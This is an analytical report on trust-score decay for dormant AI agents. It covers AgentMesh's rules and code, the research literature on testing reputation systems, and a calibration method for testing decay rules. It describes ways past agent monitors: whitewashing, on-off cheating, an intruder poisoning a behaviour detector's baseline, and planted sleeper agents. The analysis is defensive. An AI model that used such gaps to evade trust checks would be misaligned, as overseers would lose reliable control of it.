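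On day 60, the same agent is untrusted under two of the rules and trusted under the third. The difference comes mostly from the rates, although the shapes of the curves also differ.

The figures for the guide depend on how to read its formula:

daily_decay = max(0, (days since last activity − 7) × 2)

The formula must mean the total loss, because Microsoft gives a maximum loss of 46 points by day 30, which is (30 − 7) × 2. Its name suggests an amount that the agent loses each day. Under that reading, the daily loss would keep growing and the agent would reach 700 on day 21. A programmer who worked from the formula alone could easily get this wrong.

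The figure of 794 is also correct only if nothing else in the score changes. The guide combines four ratings instead of the specification's five. The behaviour rating has a weight of 25% and "resets to 500 after 30 days with no anomalies". A dormant agent can't produce anomalies, so if the reset applies to every agent, one with a perfect behaviour rating of 1,000 would lose another 125 points from its overall score, while one with a rating of 300 would gain 50. Microsoft probably meant the reset to help agents recover from old penalties, but the rule doesn't restrict it to penalised agents.

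### How the software applies decay

The Rust library calculates decay each time a program requests a score, so a dormant agent doesn't keep its old tier until its next job. When the agent succeeds or fails, the library applies the decay, then adds 10 points for a success or subtracts 50 for a failure, and saves the result.

However, it doesn't save scores to disk unless the developer supplies a file location. Without one, restarting the program deletes every record and each agent becomes unknown again, so an agent whose score had decayed to zero would return to 500.

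In the Python version, by contrast, decay belongs to a separate component that keeps its own scores, according to Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*. Decay takes effect only when the application calls `apply_temporal_decay`. The tutorial's final example is meant to show all the components working together, but it omits the decay component and checks permissions using a score from the other scoring component. A company that copied the example would have no time decay unless it added the decay component and connected the two scores itself.

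The rules also start counting from different events. The guide counts from the last activity, so routine logins could keep an otherwise idle agent at a score of 900 forever. The specification counts from the last positive signal, which is closer to the last outcome that somebody checked.

### Agents that work once a day

The specification's decay rate is also a problem for working agents. An agent that does one good job a day loses 48 points between jobs and regains 5 for the positive signal, a net loss of 43. Starting from 900, it falls below 700 on the fifth day and below 300 on the fourteenth. An idle agent would fall below 300 after 12.5 days, so doing a good job every day delays the drop by little more than a day. The working agent's score eventually moves between 100 and 105.

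To keep its score level, an agent needs 9.6 positive signals a day, or about 14 each weekday if it doesn't work weekends. In the Python tutorial, a completed task produces two signals, one for compliance and one for quality. If both earned the bonus, the agent would still need to complete five tasks well every day.

These losses are large compared with the penalties for bad conduct. Under the specification's default settings, an agent loses 100 points for the most severe trust event and the same number for fifty hours of silence. An agent that stops work at 5 p.m. on Friday and starts again at 9 a.m. on Monday loses 128 points, more than it would for a critical policy violation.

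The Rust library is stricter still. An agent that completes a good job every hour, day and night, settles at a score of about 200, in the untrusted tier. It would need a success roughly every 24 minutes to stay at 500. An agent at 900 loses 45 points after an hour of inactivity, almost as many as it would lose for a failed job. This rate of decay might suit a service that handles requests constantly, but it would make the score useless for the finance department's agents.

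The guide avoids this problem, because any activity within the past seven days prevents decay altogether.

The specification also doesn't explain how decay fits with its five ratings, which are moving averages that change only when a new signal arrives. If a system recalculates the total from these ratings after each job, one job could restore everything that decay has removed. The loss remains if the system instead subtracts decay from a stored total, so a designer has to choose between the two methods.

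### Unknown agents with higher scores

Under the specification, an agent that starts at 900 falls below a new agent's score of 500 after 200 hours (just over eight days). After 400 hours it has 100 points, and would need 80 positive signals to catch up with a new agent even if decay stopped. This gives owners a reason for whitewashing. Setting a floor at a new agent's score would remove that reason.

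In the Rust library, an agent needs 500 points by default to count as trusted, and unknown agents get exactly 500. A new agent therefore passes this check, as one of the library's tests confirms, but an established partner with 900 points would fail it after less than 12 hours of silence.

The specification has a similar weakness when a system can't find an agent's score. The system must then return 500, which is enough for the specification's "allow" setting, even though one of its design principles is that any failed trust check must lead to denial, never to "a permissive default". If a dormant agent had a score of 100 and its record disappeared, its score would rise to 500.

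Other checks limit the damage. The companion specification requires agents to prove their identity to each other by exchanging signed messages, called a handshake, and rejects agents that aren't in the registry. Its default threshold for trusting another agent is 700, so a score of 500 isn't enough. But a program that skips these checks and relies only on the Rust library's trust check would let the unknown agent through.

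The guide handles newcomers more sensibly. A registered agent starts at 600 if it has a verified human sponsor and at 450 if it has no sponsor, while an unregistered agent found on the network starts at 200. A verified partner always ranks above all of them because its score never decays below 700.

### Whether silence can lead to revocation

Under the specification's default settings, an agent automatically loses its credentials when its score falls below 300, even if the drop is due to decay. At 2 points an hour, an agent at 900 falls to 300 in 12.5 days and a new agent at 500 does so in 100 hours, so a new agent could lose its credentials over a long weekend.

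The available code and documentation don't show an agent losing trust through silence and then being revoked. The trust code in the Rust library reports a tier but doesn't revoke anything. In the Python tutorial, the component that revokes agents below 300 uses its own scores, which the tutorial doesn't connect to the component that applies decay. The companion specification permits a system to revoke trust at or below 300 but doesn't require it. Whether silence leads to revocation depends on how each company connects the parts, so a designer should test this with an idle agent before going live.

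Losing its credentials is a small problem for a dormant agent. The specification gives credentials a default life of 15 minutes, so a returning agent needs new ones anyway. Losing its identity would be much more serious, because the specification forbids reactivating a revoked identity. The owner would have to register the agent again, and its record would no longer count. Revoking an identity makes sense after a takeover, but it is excessive after two weeks of inactivity.

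### A behaviour detector with nothing to compare

AgentMesh also has a detector for sudden changes in an agent's behaviour, which could reveal that an intruder has taken over. It compares the agent's actions in the past hour with its actions over the past 30 days. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes of actions are the same and grows as they differ:

divergence = sum over all actions of recent share × ln(recent share / baseline share)

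The detector raises an alert when the divergence exceeds 0.5. Suppose emails normally make up 5% of an agent's actions and rise to 30%. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.95), or 0.32, which is too low to raise an alert. An increase to 40% would raise one, because the divergence would be 0.56. The detector is much more sensitive to new kinds of action, because their baseline share is almost zero. One such action among 20 gives a divergence of about 0.95.

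This sensitivity would be useful when a dormant agent returns, but the detector needs at least five recent actions and five baseline actions. After 60 days of silence, the 30-day baseline contains no actions from before the break, so the detector can't compare the agent's new behaviour with its old behaviour.

The result depends on whether the baseline includes the past hour, which the specification leaves unclear. If it does, the detector compares the new actions with themselves and finds no difference. If it doesn't, the detector has to wait until five of the new actions are more than an hour old, and then treats them as normal. In either case, if an intruder took over the agent during the break, the intruder's own actions would form the baseline. An agent that runs quarterly would have the same problem on every run.

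The Python tutorial contains an unintended example of this. The code records 100 ordinary actions, then 20 unusual ones, and immediately checks for a change. All 120 actions happen within the same hour, so under the specification's rules the check shouldn't produce an alert.

A simple remedy is to save the mix of actions from the agent's last 30 working days for as long as the agent is dormant. The detector could then compare the agent's actions with that mix on its first day back. Some differences would be harmless, since the agent may have returned for a different job, but a person should be checking its work at that stage anyway.

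### The guide's floors

Microsoft set the guide's floors to prevent scheduled downtime from locking agents out. A verified partner's score can't decay below 700, and a trusted agent's can't decay below 500. The concern is reasonable, because the other two rules quickly penalise an agent for being idle over a weekend.

At the guide's slow decay rate, however, the floor does little for scheduled agents. A quarterly agent that starts at 900 falls to 734 after 90 days, so it never reaches the floor. The floor affects a verified partner only after 107 days of silence. It most benefits the agents that have been silent longest, many of which are probably abandoned.

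The floor also equals the 700 points an agent needs to deploy software under the guide's recommended settings for ordinary companies. A verified partner would therefore keep that permission however long it stayed silent. The stricter settings for regulated industries require 800 points, so the agent would lose the permission on day 58.

The guide doesn't require any checks before a dormant agent resumes work. When the agent next acts, its score stops falling and starts to rise. The guide limits gains to 50 points a day and requires seven days of observation before a promotion, but these rules don't affect permissions the agent has kept.

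The rule for the floor is also ambiguous. Microsoft ties it to the agent's "current tier", but an agent at 900 drops into the trusted tier on day 8, when its score reaches 898. If the software then uses the floor for trusted agents, the minimum score becomes 500 instead of 700. To get the result Microsoft describes, the software has to record which tier the agent was in when it went silent. The guide gives no floor for standard agents, so a new agent at 600 could fall into the probationary tier on day 58, lose its write access and need a manual review.

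A company wouldn't need the floor if its system added extra decay only once an agent was overdue. The agent's owner could register the date its scheduled downtime ends. This would protect the quarterly agent without giving an abandoned one permanent access.

### Evidence for the default values

Microsoft's specifications, calibration guide, tutorial and announcements contain no calibration data or field results for any of the three decay rates. The calibration guide recommends values without explaining how Microsoft chose them. It doesn't compare these values with how often agents change while idle, or with how well agents perform when they return.

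In the launch announcement, Microsoft writes that scoring with decay "turned out to be a much better model" than dividing agents into trusted and untrusted, but gives no measurements. It also reports more than 9,500 software tests, which can show that the code works as intended but not that the decay rate is a good one. The decay tests in the toolkit's Rust version 3.2.2 check that a score of 1,000 falls to 950 after one hour and 903 after two. They don't test any silence longer than two hours with decay switched on.

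The Rust default gives a half-life of 13.5 hours. The half-life estimated from the finance department's logs was about 277 days, nearly 500 times longer. That estimate is invented and rough, but the default would make sense only for an agent that changed extremely often.

Companies can change these settings, and mosiddi warns that they must review and customise the toolkit's sample policies before using them in production. In the Rust library, an hourly multiplier of 0.99958 would give a half-life of about 69 days. Scores would still decay towards zero, so a long-silent agent would end up below 500, the library's score for an unknown agent.

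## How trust models have been validated

Researchers who propose a trust model usually publish a test of it, which Microsoft has not done for its decay rates. The test is most often a simulation the researchers wrote themselves. They create a population of good and bad agents, let them interact, and record whether the trust scores direct work to the good ones.

The main advantage of a simulation is that the researcher sets each agent's true success rate and can compare the trust score with it. A real agent's true rate is unknown, so researchers can't directly check whether a score of 0.70 is accurate. They can also run years of simulated work in a short time.

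### Designers who set their own tests

The researcher who designs a trust model also decides how the bad agents in its tests behave. Jøsang, one of the designers of the Beta score, criticised this practice in *Robustness of Trust and Reputation Systems* (2010). He wrote that designers mostly test robustness with simple scenarios of their own, which don't reliably show how a system would perform in a realistic setting. Kerr and Cohen had made a similar complaint in *An Experimental Testbed for Evaluation of Trust and Reputation Systems* (2009).

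*Decision making matters* (Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues, 2013) says that new models often perform best in these tests because their designers build the tests around the models' strong points. It argues that a complete evaluation must also include situations that break a model's assumptions. ReputationChain's test of slower decay, for example, included no companies that became unreliable.

Comparisons between trust models are scarce. *An Evaluation Framework for Reputation Management Systems* describes a literature focused on new algorithms, and Irissappane, Jiang and Zhang complain that researchers compare their systems with very few others. Repeating a simulation many times reduces the effect of luck, but it can't replace these comparisons or correct an unrealistic assumption about how bad agents behave.

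### The art-appraisal game

One remedy is a shared testbed, a simulated environment that a neutral party builds and anyone can use. *A Design Foundation for a Trust-Modeling Experimental Testbed* said the field had no agreed benchmarks and proposed the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed. In *A Demonstration of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) Testbed*, Fullam, Klos and colleagues presented it as both a competition between trust models and a set of tools for experiments.

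In the game Salehi-Abari and White describe in *DART*, agents earn money by appraising paintings, but each has expertise in only some of them. For the rest, an agent has to rely on others, so it needs to work out whose opinions are reliable. Agents can also ask one another whom to trust. More accurate appraisals bring in more money and more paintings to appraise later. The agent with the most money at the end wins.

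In the competition, designers' models faced opponents written by other people. However, winning depended on more than the quality of an agent's trust estimates. Its earnings also depended on its own expertise and how it used the estimates, and an early lead could grow because successful agents received more work.

The ART rules also excluded some important kinds of cheating. Salehi-Abari and White note that collusion was hard to study because each entrant controlled a single agent, which competed against all the others. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, add that every transaction had the same price, so no agent could build trust on small deals and then cheat on a large one. ART is also a poor setting for studying dormancy, because an agent that stops appraising paintings stops earning.

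### Sellers who profit by cheating

Kerr and Cohen built a simulated marketplace to test whether a seller could make more money by cheating than by being honest. They later turned it into a testbed for other researchers, described in *TREET* (2010). They considered the ART testbed a successful competition platform but less suitable for general experiments.

The original marketplace had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a deliberate cheating strategy. Buyers paid in advance and learned only 14 days later whether a seller had cheated them. Each simulation lasted 1,000 days, and the results cover the last 500, after the market had settled.

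Honest sellers kept 25% of the price as profit. Cheats sent nothing and kept the whole price, so they could earn as much from a quarter of the sales.

Kerr and Cohen tested five models:

- Tran and Cohen's model, in which buyers learn only from their own purchases.
- The Beta system, which pools reports from all buyers.
- TRAVOS, in which buyers ask others only when their own experience is too limited.
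- Yu and Singh's model, which records uncertainty separately from the belief that a seller will cheat.
- Basic Trunits, which makes sellers put up units of trust as security for each sale.

The table shows a cheating seller's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's. Above 100%, cheating pays better than honesty.

| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
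| Cheat at random half the time | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Be honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, then open a new account | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Always cheat, and keep opening new accounts | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Use the last three strategies at once | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

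Four of the five models passed a test against sellers that cheated at random, which is the kind of test designers usually set. All five failed against sellers that combined three simple strategies, even though these sellers didn't know which model the buyers were using. Kerr and Cohen had designed one of the five, Basic Trunits, so they were not just choosing attacks that made their rivals look bad.

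In another strategy, sellers offered the same goods through many accounts, which made buyers more likely to pick one of those accounts by chance. These sellers didn't cheat, but they earned three to five times as much as ordinary honest sellers under every model.

Kerr and Cohen gave the models some advantages. Buyers always told one another the truth and could see every report. Kerr and Cohen also timed the attacks arbitrarily instead of looking for the most profitable settings. However, two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest, and opening a new account was free. Each result comes from a single run, although Kerr and Cohen say the runs were very consistent.

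The finance department could prevent the strategies that use new accounts by linking each agent to its owner. It would still be exposed to agents that do small jobs well and large ones badly, a strategy that made cheating profitable under the Beta system. The 14-day delay is also realistic, since a wrong ledger entry may go unnoticed until a supplier complains. The results don't show whether decay would help, because Kerr and Cohen describe the Beta system as counting honest and dishonest sales and don't mention its forgetting factor.

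Salehi-Abari and White built their own testbed, DART, partly because the marketplace has so many settings that when a cheat succeeds, the cause may be either the trust model or the market around it. They grade a model's weakness by how much an attacker has to know. At the lowest level, the attack works only for certain settings, which the attacker must know. At the highest, it works under any conditions without that knowledge. Kerr and Cohen's combined strategy comes close to the highest level, though they didn't try every setting.

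### Separating the score from the decision

Jelenc and colleagues found a different problem with testbeds that judge a model by its user's earnings. Most trust models produce scores without specifying how to use them, so the testbed has to add a decision rule, such as always choosing the agent with the highest score. An unsuitable rule could make a good model do badly.

Their Alpha Testbed can take this choice away from the model. At each step, the testbed picks an agent to do a job and gives the same outcome, along with the same opinions from other agents, to every trust model under test. Each model then updates its scores. The testbed knows every agent's true quality, so it can check how well the scores rank them:

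accuracy = 1/2 + (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (*n* × (*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of agents. A perfect ranking gets 1, a completely reversed one gets 0, and a model that gives every agent the same score gets 0.5. If three agents have true qualities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a model swaps the two weaker ones, it ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 0.67.

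When a model includes a rule for choosing partners, the testbed also measures utility, which is the total quality of the chosen agents divided by the total from always choosing the best one. In one example, a user tries five agents of varying quality once each. Accuracy reaches 1 after the fifth job, but utility is only about 0.5 because the user had to work with the poor agents to identify them. The finance department's trial jobs for dormant agents would likewise lower utility at first, even if they made the scores much more accurate.

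Jelenc and colleagues tested five well-known trust models with two decision rules and found that the choice of rule affected the models' performance. The recent negotiation study similarly found that trust scores clearly helped agents reach agreement only when the agents had instructions on how to use them.

Letting the testbed assign the jobs avoids a problem in testing decay. A rule that always picks the highest score may never give an idle agent any work, and the test then can't measure how good that agent would have been.

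A model can have perfect accuracy in the Alpha Testbed and still give agents the wrong permissions, because the accuracy measure depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the invoice agent's true success rate after a long silence is 0.70, and a busy agent's true rate and score are both 0.75. If one decay rule gives the invoice agent 0.70 and another gives it 0.40, both get the same accuracy, since both rank the two agents correctly. But a score of 0.70 would let the invoice agent prepare real ledger entries, while 0.40 would limit it to working on copies.

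### Two models under rapid change

Some researchers have tested how trust models cope when agents change. In *A Biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Lygizou and Kalles (2025) compared FIRE with their own model, Create Assemblies (CA), which is based on how connections between neurons strengthen and weaken.

In FIRE, a consumer (an agent that needs a service) chooses a provider based on its own experience, reports from other consumers, the provider's role, and references that the provider carries. In CA, the consumer broadcasts the task and the quality it wants, and each nearby provider decides whether to accept by checking its own record of similar tasks. If no provider accepts, the consumer asks for a lower quality.

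A CA provider stores a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1 for each combination of consumer and task. It starts at 0.5 if the provider has no relevant experience, and the provider accepts a task only if *w* is at least 0.5. With the settings in the experiments, the weight changes as follows:

after a success: new *w* = *w* + 0.1 × (1 − *w*)

after a failure: new *w* = *w* − 0.1 × (1 − *w*)

The second rule makes a good record hard to lose, because a failure has little effect when *w* is close to 1. A provider that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.95 after 22 successes. If it then fails every time, it stops accepting the task only after 25 failures. This probably helps explain why FIRE coped better than the original CA in earlier tests where providers changed suddenly.

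Lygizou and Kalles therefore added a shortcut. If a provider's latest result on a task is zero or negative, the provider marks itself as bad at that task. When it next receives a request for at least acceptable quality, it lowers its weight to 0.45 and refuses the request.

Lygizou and Kalles tested the new version of CA on a testbed based on one from FIRE's original paper, which makes the comparison with FIRE fairer than a testbed designed for CA would. Agents occupied random positions in a spherical world and could deal only with others nearby. Each job gave the consumer a benefit between −10 and +10. Half the providers were beneficial, and the other half were harmful or erratic. Lygizou and Kalles averaged the benefit across consumers for their first job, second job and so on, then compared the models at each point using a statistical test at the 95% confidence level.

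The table compares the new version of CA with FIRE in 13 of the 14 experiments. It omits the experiment that replaced up to 20% of providers per round.

| What changed | Which model did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CA, except on the first job |
| Providers had a 10% chance per round of shifting by up to 1 point in quality | CA in early jobs after the first, then FIRE by a small margin |
| Providers had a 2% chance per round of switching to a different type | CA, except on the first job |
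| Up to 2%, 5% or 10% of providers were new each round | CA |
| Up to 30% of providers were new each round | FIRE |
| Up to 2%, 5% or 10% of consumers were new each round | CA |
| Consumers or providers moved around | CA, except on the first job |
| Several kinds of change at once | CA |

The new version also beat the old one by an average of 2 points when providers switched type.

CA did best when changes were sudden, and FIRE did slightly better when they were gradual. This is probably because CA's shortcut depends on whether a result is above zero, which quickly detects a good provider that turns bad, but not one that slips from excellent to mediocre. FIRE did better when many providers were new because it used other consumers' reports. A new CA provider has no record and has to learn what it can do by trying.

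One reason to be cautious about these results is that Lygizou and Kalles designed the shortcut after seeing where the first version failed, then tested it under the same kinds of conditions. They also varied the number of simulation runs between experiments "to achieve statistically significant results". With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so the size of a difference is more informative than whether it is statistically significant. Their measure of benefit also excludes the time CA consumers spend waiting while they ask for progressively lower quality.

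The biggest limitation is that Lygizou and Kalles assumed every provider was honest. They argue that CA resists on-off behaviour because consumers don't choose providers by reputation. But a dishonest provider doesn't need a reputation in CA, since it can ignore its own record and accept every task. Lygizou and Kalles acknowledge this risk and suggest financial penalties. The finance department couldn't use CA to control access to its ledger, because an intruder who took over the invoice agent would also take over the decision about whether to trust it.

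CA's weights also don't fall with time, so a provider that became unreliable while idle would accept its next job based on its old record. A provider that improved could keep refusing a task, because in the published pseudocode it removes the mark against itself only after a positive result on that same task.

### Looking for changes across a group

Lygizou and Kalles also describe RaPTaR, a system that Player and Griffiths published in 2020. It works alongside an existing trust model and tries to give that model only evidence that reflects agents' current behaviour. RaPTaR compares outcomes from a group of agents using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. It also records how behaviour changes from one pattern to another, to anticipate changes that repeat.

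In experiments, RaPTaR detected and responded to random changes, but with limited accuracy. Short records are one possible reason. For pass-or-fail jobs with 20 outcomes before a change and 20 after it, the usual threshold for detecting the change is a difference in success rate of about 43 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 60% would normally go unnoticed. With 50 outcomes on each side, the threshold drops to about 27 points, and the same fall would usually be detected.

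Pooling outcomes from a group provides these larger numbers sooner and could also help with dormant agents. If several agents use the same language model and the active ones start making more mistakes after an update, the department has a reason to trust the idle ones less. Pooling wouldn't reveal a change that affected only one agent, such as a stolen key.

### Evidence from online communities

Records of human activity cover much longer periods than most experiments and include people who actually stopped taking part. Vranić and colleagues studied Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, using a reputation model that lowers a member's score during inactivity. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues later applied the model to Voat, a discussion site that attracted users after Reddit banned some of its communities (*Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*,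 2025).

Each time a member posts or comments, the model reduces the old reputation to account for the time that has passed, then adds:

1 + 2 × (1 − 1/(*A* + 1))

Here *A* is the number of consecutive contributions since the member's last gap in activity. A contribution adds 2 points when *A* is 1 and nearly 3 after a long streak. The forgetting factor is 0.96. If it applies once a day, reputation halves in about 17 days and falls to 9% of its original value after 60.

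Tomašević and colleagues took these values from the Stack Exchange work instead of estimating new ones for Voat, arguing that the sites have a similar structure. They also report that the earlier research found a stable core of high-reputation members to be crucial to sustaining a community.

This is useful evidence about participation, but it doesn't show whether anyone is trustworthy. The model counts contributions regardless of content, so an insult earns as many points as a helpful answer, and a member could earn a high reputation by posting abuse every day. Toxic language in the Voat communities studied doubled over time.

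The link between reputation and a healthy community is partly built into the model. Frequent posters have high scores by definition, so a community with an active core will have a high average. Tomašević and colleagues calculate their averages only from members with a reputation of at least 1. If the decay factor applies daily, someone with a reputation of 4.5 who stops posting drops out of the average after about 37 days. The averages therefore contain little information about long-dormant members.

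To justify a decay rate for trust scores, researchers would need to know whether people's contributions were worse after a long absence. A half-life that describes how quickly members lose their place in a community could be far too short for a program that reconciles invoices, or too long for a program that its supplier updates every week.

### Tests with language-model agents

The negotiation study and the DynaTrust experiments improve on older simulations by using real language models, which misunderstand instructions and make mistakes that their designers didn't program. Older simulations usually drew each outcome at random, using a probability that the researcher had chosen. Some recent work still does this, including that of Nipu and colleagues.

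Researchers still plant the faults themselves, as with the saboteur in the negotiation study and DynaTrust's sleeper agents. They know which agents are bad, so they can count detections exactly. However, planted faults are usually more frequent and clear-cut than real ones. A saboteur that opposes every deal is probably easier to recognise than an agent that makes slightly more mistakes after an update.

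The tests are also short. If DynaTrust's 100-turn example took a day, decay at 1% a day would barely change any score, so the test couldn't distinguish that rate from no decay. Even Johnson's 500-round simulation, which included a decay rule, didn't measure the rule's effect.

Designers also choose what to compare their systems with. DynaTrust did better than AgentShield, which has no memory. This supports keeping a record of each agent's conduct, but it doesn't show that DynaTrust's way of updating scores is better than an ordinary Beta score with a forgetting factor. Tests that remove one part of a system at a time are more informative, and Li and colleagues ran these too.

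In all of these cases, the people who proposed the system also tested it. Kerr and Cohen's marketplace shows why outside testing matters. Real deployments could provide another check, but their records rarely show how each agent really behaved, and the ratings may be fake, as many on Ethereum appeared to be.

### The missing test

None of these experiments covers an agent that goes idle, changes while idle and then returns to work, though several cover part of that sequence. ReputationChain's companies had idle periods but never became less reliable, and the test of Cairn's decay didn't measure whether the lower score better predicted the agent's performance on its next job.

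The comparison between CA and FIRE comes closest to testing dormancy, though it was not designed to. Providers could switch type in any round, whether or not they had work. With a 2% chance of switching each round, half would have switched at least once within 35 rounds, so some must have changed between jobs. But Lygizou and Kalles averaged the results over all providers, without separating those that had just worked from those that had long been idle.

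The four basic decay rules gave the invoice agent scores between 0.47 and 0.86 after 60 days of silence. These experiments provide no direct evidence about which score would best predict how well the agent does its next job.

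## Testing a decay rule before relying on it

The finance department can test a decay rule itself. Its logs record how agents performed after dormant periods, and a simulation can cover situations missing from the logs.

### Step 1: State what the score predicts

A score can only be right or wrong about a specific event, such as whether a reviewer accepts the invoice agent's next reconciliation job. The event's definition should name the kind of job, who judges it and a deadline for the verdict. Without a deadline, a supplier's complaint in June could turn a job that counted as a success in March into a failure.

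Some published scores, such as Bhardwaj's rating of software skills and Microsoft's 1,000-point scale, are not probabilities. The department could use old logs to find the success rate for each band of scores, then test those rates instead.

The risk of a takeover needs a separate test, because takeovers are too rare to show up in an average.

### Step 2: Replay the logs

For each past silence, the department calculates the score that the rule would have given just before the agent's next job. It then compares that score with the job's outcome. It uses only the first outcome after each silence, because later scores also draw on new evidence.

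The calculation can use only what the department knew at the time. If a reviewer reversed an old verdict in May, the score for 1 April has to use the original verdict. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, warn against the similar mistake of confusing what the person running a simulation knows with the information available to the method.

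A log that nobody can edit makes the replay easier. Cairn only adds entries to its log, so a replay reproduces its past scores exactly. Chard and colleagues point out that new formulas can run on the same log alongside the current one.

The department should choose its decay rate using the older logs and test it on the newer ones. Otherwise, a rate that fits a few chance results will look better than it is. The department can then group the returns by length of silence and compare each group's average score with the share of its jobs that reviewers accepted.

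### Calibration and the Brier score

A score is calibrated if it matches the success rate of the agents that receive it, so about 70% of agents with a score of 0.70 should do their next job acceptably. Suppose 100 agents with the invoice agent's record return after 60 days, and 70 of them do their next job acceptably. Then the static score of 0.86 was 0.16 too high, and a decayed score of 0.70 was right.

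The Brier score measures the size of such errors. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The two forecasts score:

forecasting 0.86: 0.70 × (0.86 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.86 − 0)² = 0.236

forecasting 0.70: 0.70 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.210

The gap is squared because any forecast that differs from the forecaster's best estimate makes the expected Brier score worse, as Siegert (2013) explains in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*. The plain average gap would reward overconfidence. In the example, it is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.70 but only 0.30 for a forecast of certain success.

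Good calibration isn't enough, because a rule that forecasts 0.70 for every agent can be well calibrated but can't identify which agents will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that is 70% confident in all its answers with one that is 95% confident in its correct answers and 30% confident in its wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are correct, their Brier scores are 0.210 and 0.029 (lower is better).

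Siegert divides the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared difference between each forecast and the success rate observed at that forecast, so it is zero when calibration is perfect. Resolution measures how much those success rates differ from the overall success rate. Uncertainty is the score from forecasting the overall success rate for every agent. Here that score is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210, and a rule that scores worse is less useful than a single average.

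Overconfidence can easily make a forecaster worse than repeating the average every time. One of Siegert's invented forecasters is exactly right in five out of six equally common situations. It still does worse than the average, only because it forecasts certainty in the sixth, where the true chance is 55%.

### When a lower score wins for the wrong reason

The better result for 0.70 shows only that 0.86 was too high. According to *Calibeating* (2022), replacing each forecast with the average outcome of the cases that received it gives the lowest Brier score possible from relabelling. Changing 0.86 to 0.70 does this. The change would lower the score just as much if the agents had been equally unreliable before they went silent, perhaps because a lenient reviewer had inflated their records.

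The data support a decay rule only if agents' success rate falls as their silences get longer. The next table shows two invented departments, each with 100 returns from dormancy at each length of silence. Every agent has a static score of 0.86, and the decay rule moves scores towards 0.5 at 1% a day.

| Length of silence | Decayed score | Success rate where silence matters | Success rate where it doesn't |
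|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.85 | 85% | 70% |
| 20 days | 0.80 | 80% | 70% |
| 60 days | 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| 120 days | 0.61 | 61% | 70% |

The Brier scores across all 400 returns are:

| Forecast | Where silence matters | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Static score of 0.86 | 0.207 | 0.236 |
| Decayed score | 0.184 | 0.220 |
| Overall success rate for every agent | 0.192 | 0.210 |

The decayed score does better than the static one in both departments, even though silence has no effect in one of them. In that department, it does better only because lower scores happen to be closer to 70%. The department can detect this by also comparing the decayed score with the overall success rate, which a useful decay rule should outperform too.

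A falling success rate can still have a cause other than silence. A coordinating agent may leave its weakest agents idle the longest, so the department should compare agents that had similar scores before they went silent. It should also look at agents that kept working over the same months. If a new invoice format lowered their success rate just as much, silence didn't cause the drop.

### Agents that never came back

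The logs contain outcomes only for dormant agents that someone reactivated. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, where only some patients get the definitive diagnostic test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this bias with "selective labels" in machine learning, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

Suppose 160 agents were silent for 60 days, and only 100 returned, of which 70 succeeded. The success rate for the whole group would be 44% if the other 60 would all have failed, and 81% if they would all have succeeded. The static score is too high in either case, but we can't tell from the logs where in that range the right score lies. Owners may have brought back only the agents they had maintained, or an earlier access rule may have kept out good agents.

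*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened to patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of a treatment decision. The department can do better by waking a random sample of the dormant agents and giving them tasks with known answers.

Results from returning agents are the right ones to use when deciding whether a returning agent may post to the ledger. To decide whether idle agents should keep their access, the department also needs results from agents that have not returned.

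### Step 3: Compare the rule with simpler ones

The department should compare its decay rule with three alternatives:

- **No decay:** the score stays at 0.86.
- **A fixed expiry date:** the record stops counting after a set period, and the score returns to 0.5.
- **Plain removal of unused access:** the department cancels the agent's credentials after a set period but leaves its score alone.

All of them should be tested on the same returns, so that luck affects them equally. Removing access doesn't produce a forecast, so it has no Brier score, but the department can still compare its cost with the others. The table uses the department where silence matters and the earlier costs of $40 for a wrong entry and $10 for a needless approval. It covers each agent's first job after its return and assumes a person approves that job if the agent has lost access.

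| Rule | 3 days | 20 days | 60 days | 120 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | $600 | $800 | $1,200 | $1,560 | $4,160 |
| Decay at 1% a day | $600 | $800 | $700 | $610 | $2,710 |
| Expiry or removal after 45 days | $600 | $800 | $700 | $610 | $2,710 |

Decay and a 45-day limit each save about a third of the cost, but the limit is easier to explain. Removing access also stops a thief from using an old key. For a single permission and agents with similar records, the decay rule adds nothing. It is more likely to be worth using if records vary widely, or if the department also uses scores to choose between agents or decide how much work to check.

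### Step 4: Simulate the return

The logs probably contain few agents that went bad while idle, and nobody can be sure which ones they are. In a simulation, the tester can choose how many agents go bad and know which ones they are.

The department can let simulated agents build records, make them dormant, alter a known share of them, and then bring them all back. It then counts how many bad entries the altered agents post before they lose permission, how many healthy agents the rule locks out, and how many jobs healthy agents need to do to recover.

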